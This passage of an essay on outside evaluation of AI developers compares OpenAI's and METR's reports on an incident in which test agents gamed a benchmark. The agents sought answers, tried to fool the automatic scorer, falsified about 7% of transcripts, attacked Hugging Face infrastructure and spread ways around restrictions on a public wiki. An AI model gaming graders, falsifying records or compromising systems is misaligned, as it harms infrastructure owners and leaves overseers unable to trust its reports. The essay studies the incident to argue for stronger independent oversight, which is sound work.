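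METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed such a lie. Repeating the most important parts of the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced this risk. METR argues that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which is surely true but is also a reason to give the next investigators more than six days.

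### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's. They disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions, and treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal those solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly aimed to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

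METR's explanation fits the order of events better than OpenAI's. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, the agents had found within four hours a way to generate the correct answer to any task, more than two days before the main attack. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. But Greenblatt also lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons, so OpenAI's account is more incomplete than wrong.

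If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can respond by hiding the answers better. If they are trying to deceive the grader, the company also has to ask whether it can trust its own records of what they did.

The OpenAI and METR reports seem to conflict on whether agents altered the logs that graders see. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made one command look like another or falsified the result. All the examples were small and obvious tests, and METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but METR believed its transcripts were the kind of record a grader would have used. Neither report mentions the discrepancy, and readers can't resolve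 it without the logs.

Some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims have no outside check. OpenAI reports that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use, though it describes some of these experiments as preliminary. METR thought the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing them was outside its remit. Whether these safeguards work matters most to OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

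### Why a university could not have done this

Earlier academic work on closed models needed little more than a user account. Nasr's team spent $200 on queries for its study of ChatGPT. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold so that it could work fast enough. OpenAI also had to switch off the cyber filters on the model METR used for analysis because they kept interfering with the work.

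A large grant might cover the computing, but it could not buy the evidence, which consisted of internal logs, the reasoning of an unreleased model, and the memories of employees who had run the tests. Only OpenAI could provide these, and it could decide whom to invite. Many academics could have done the investigators' analysis equally well, though, since tracing a random sample of messages to find out how much data is missing is ordinary statistics.

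OpenAI named three outside investigators, METR, Redwood and CrowdStrike, none of which is a university. Academics had supplied the benchmark, and the agents read their paper describing it, which gave them the idea that a scorer would check their transcripts. Other researchers cannot repeat METR's analysis from the published reports, which contain only a few dozen quotations from the agents and many summaries. Researchers would need the full transcripts to check how often agents falsified a result or why they joined the attack.

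Outsiders can sometimes find traces of agents without anyone's permission. The Next Web describes edits to a public wiki in which agents appeared to share ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their work. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. A university group could study this public evidence, while OpenAI could also check its own records. The public evidence alone could not prove whose agents they were, because anyone can choose such a name and many other companies use the same cloud.

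### The incentives of outside evaluators

In an unusually frank footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An academic who depends on a company for data faces similar pressure but can usually study something else if the company withdraws, while an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models has far fewer alternatives.

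METR accepts free credits but no payment from the companies it assesses, so it must get its money elsewhere, for example from donors. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. CrowdStrike, by contrast, was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, according to OpenAI's technical report. A firm in that role may do excellent technical work, but it works for the company under investigation.

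OpenAI influenced the timing, scope and publication of METR's review, a risk Brundage and colleagues had warned about in January. The review was still considerably better than an internal inquiry alone, because it produced a second account that contradicts the first on important points. It also came close to the "structured access" that Besiroglu and colleagues recommended. Its main weakness is that it depended on OpenAI's permission. A company with something worse to hide could have refused, or ended the visits after the first critical draft.

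Government evaluators have more secure funding, but not necessarily more secure access to models. The UK's AISI, which helped develop the automatic attack on Anthropic's filters, did not receive the company's Mythos 5.1 before release. According to reports in September 2026, it was also excluded from early access to later models, though according to one in October, Washington had reversed course. If those reports are right, a British public body's ability to test American models depends partly on the US government, whatever the developers want. Like other customers, AISI can attack a model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided that it is safe enough to sell.

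### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can watch how it develops and tests its models. This could correct one of the main faults of the August investigation, in which METR arrived after the breach and worked mostly on a single week of activity. Someone already inside OpenAI in May or June might have seen the agents' first messages and questioned the decision to let the tests continue.

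How much the pledges achieve will depend on terms like those METR had to negotiate. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's approval to publish is in much the same position as an employee. The company could reasonably remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but the evaluator should be free to say what the company removed and which requests it refused. It would also help if someone other than the developer appointed the evaluators and decided when their work ended, because then the developer could not end their access over a critical report.

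Universities could supply some of the outside evaluators if companies made academics eligible. A professor with a permanent post has less to lose than an evaluation organisation if a company is displeased, and could use experience with one developer when studying another. The work would suit doctoral students less well unless the agreement guaranteed that they could publish the methods and main results after a fixed delay.
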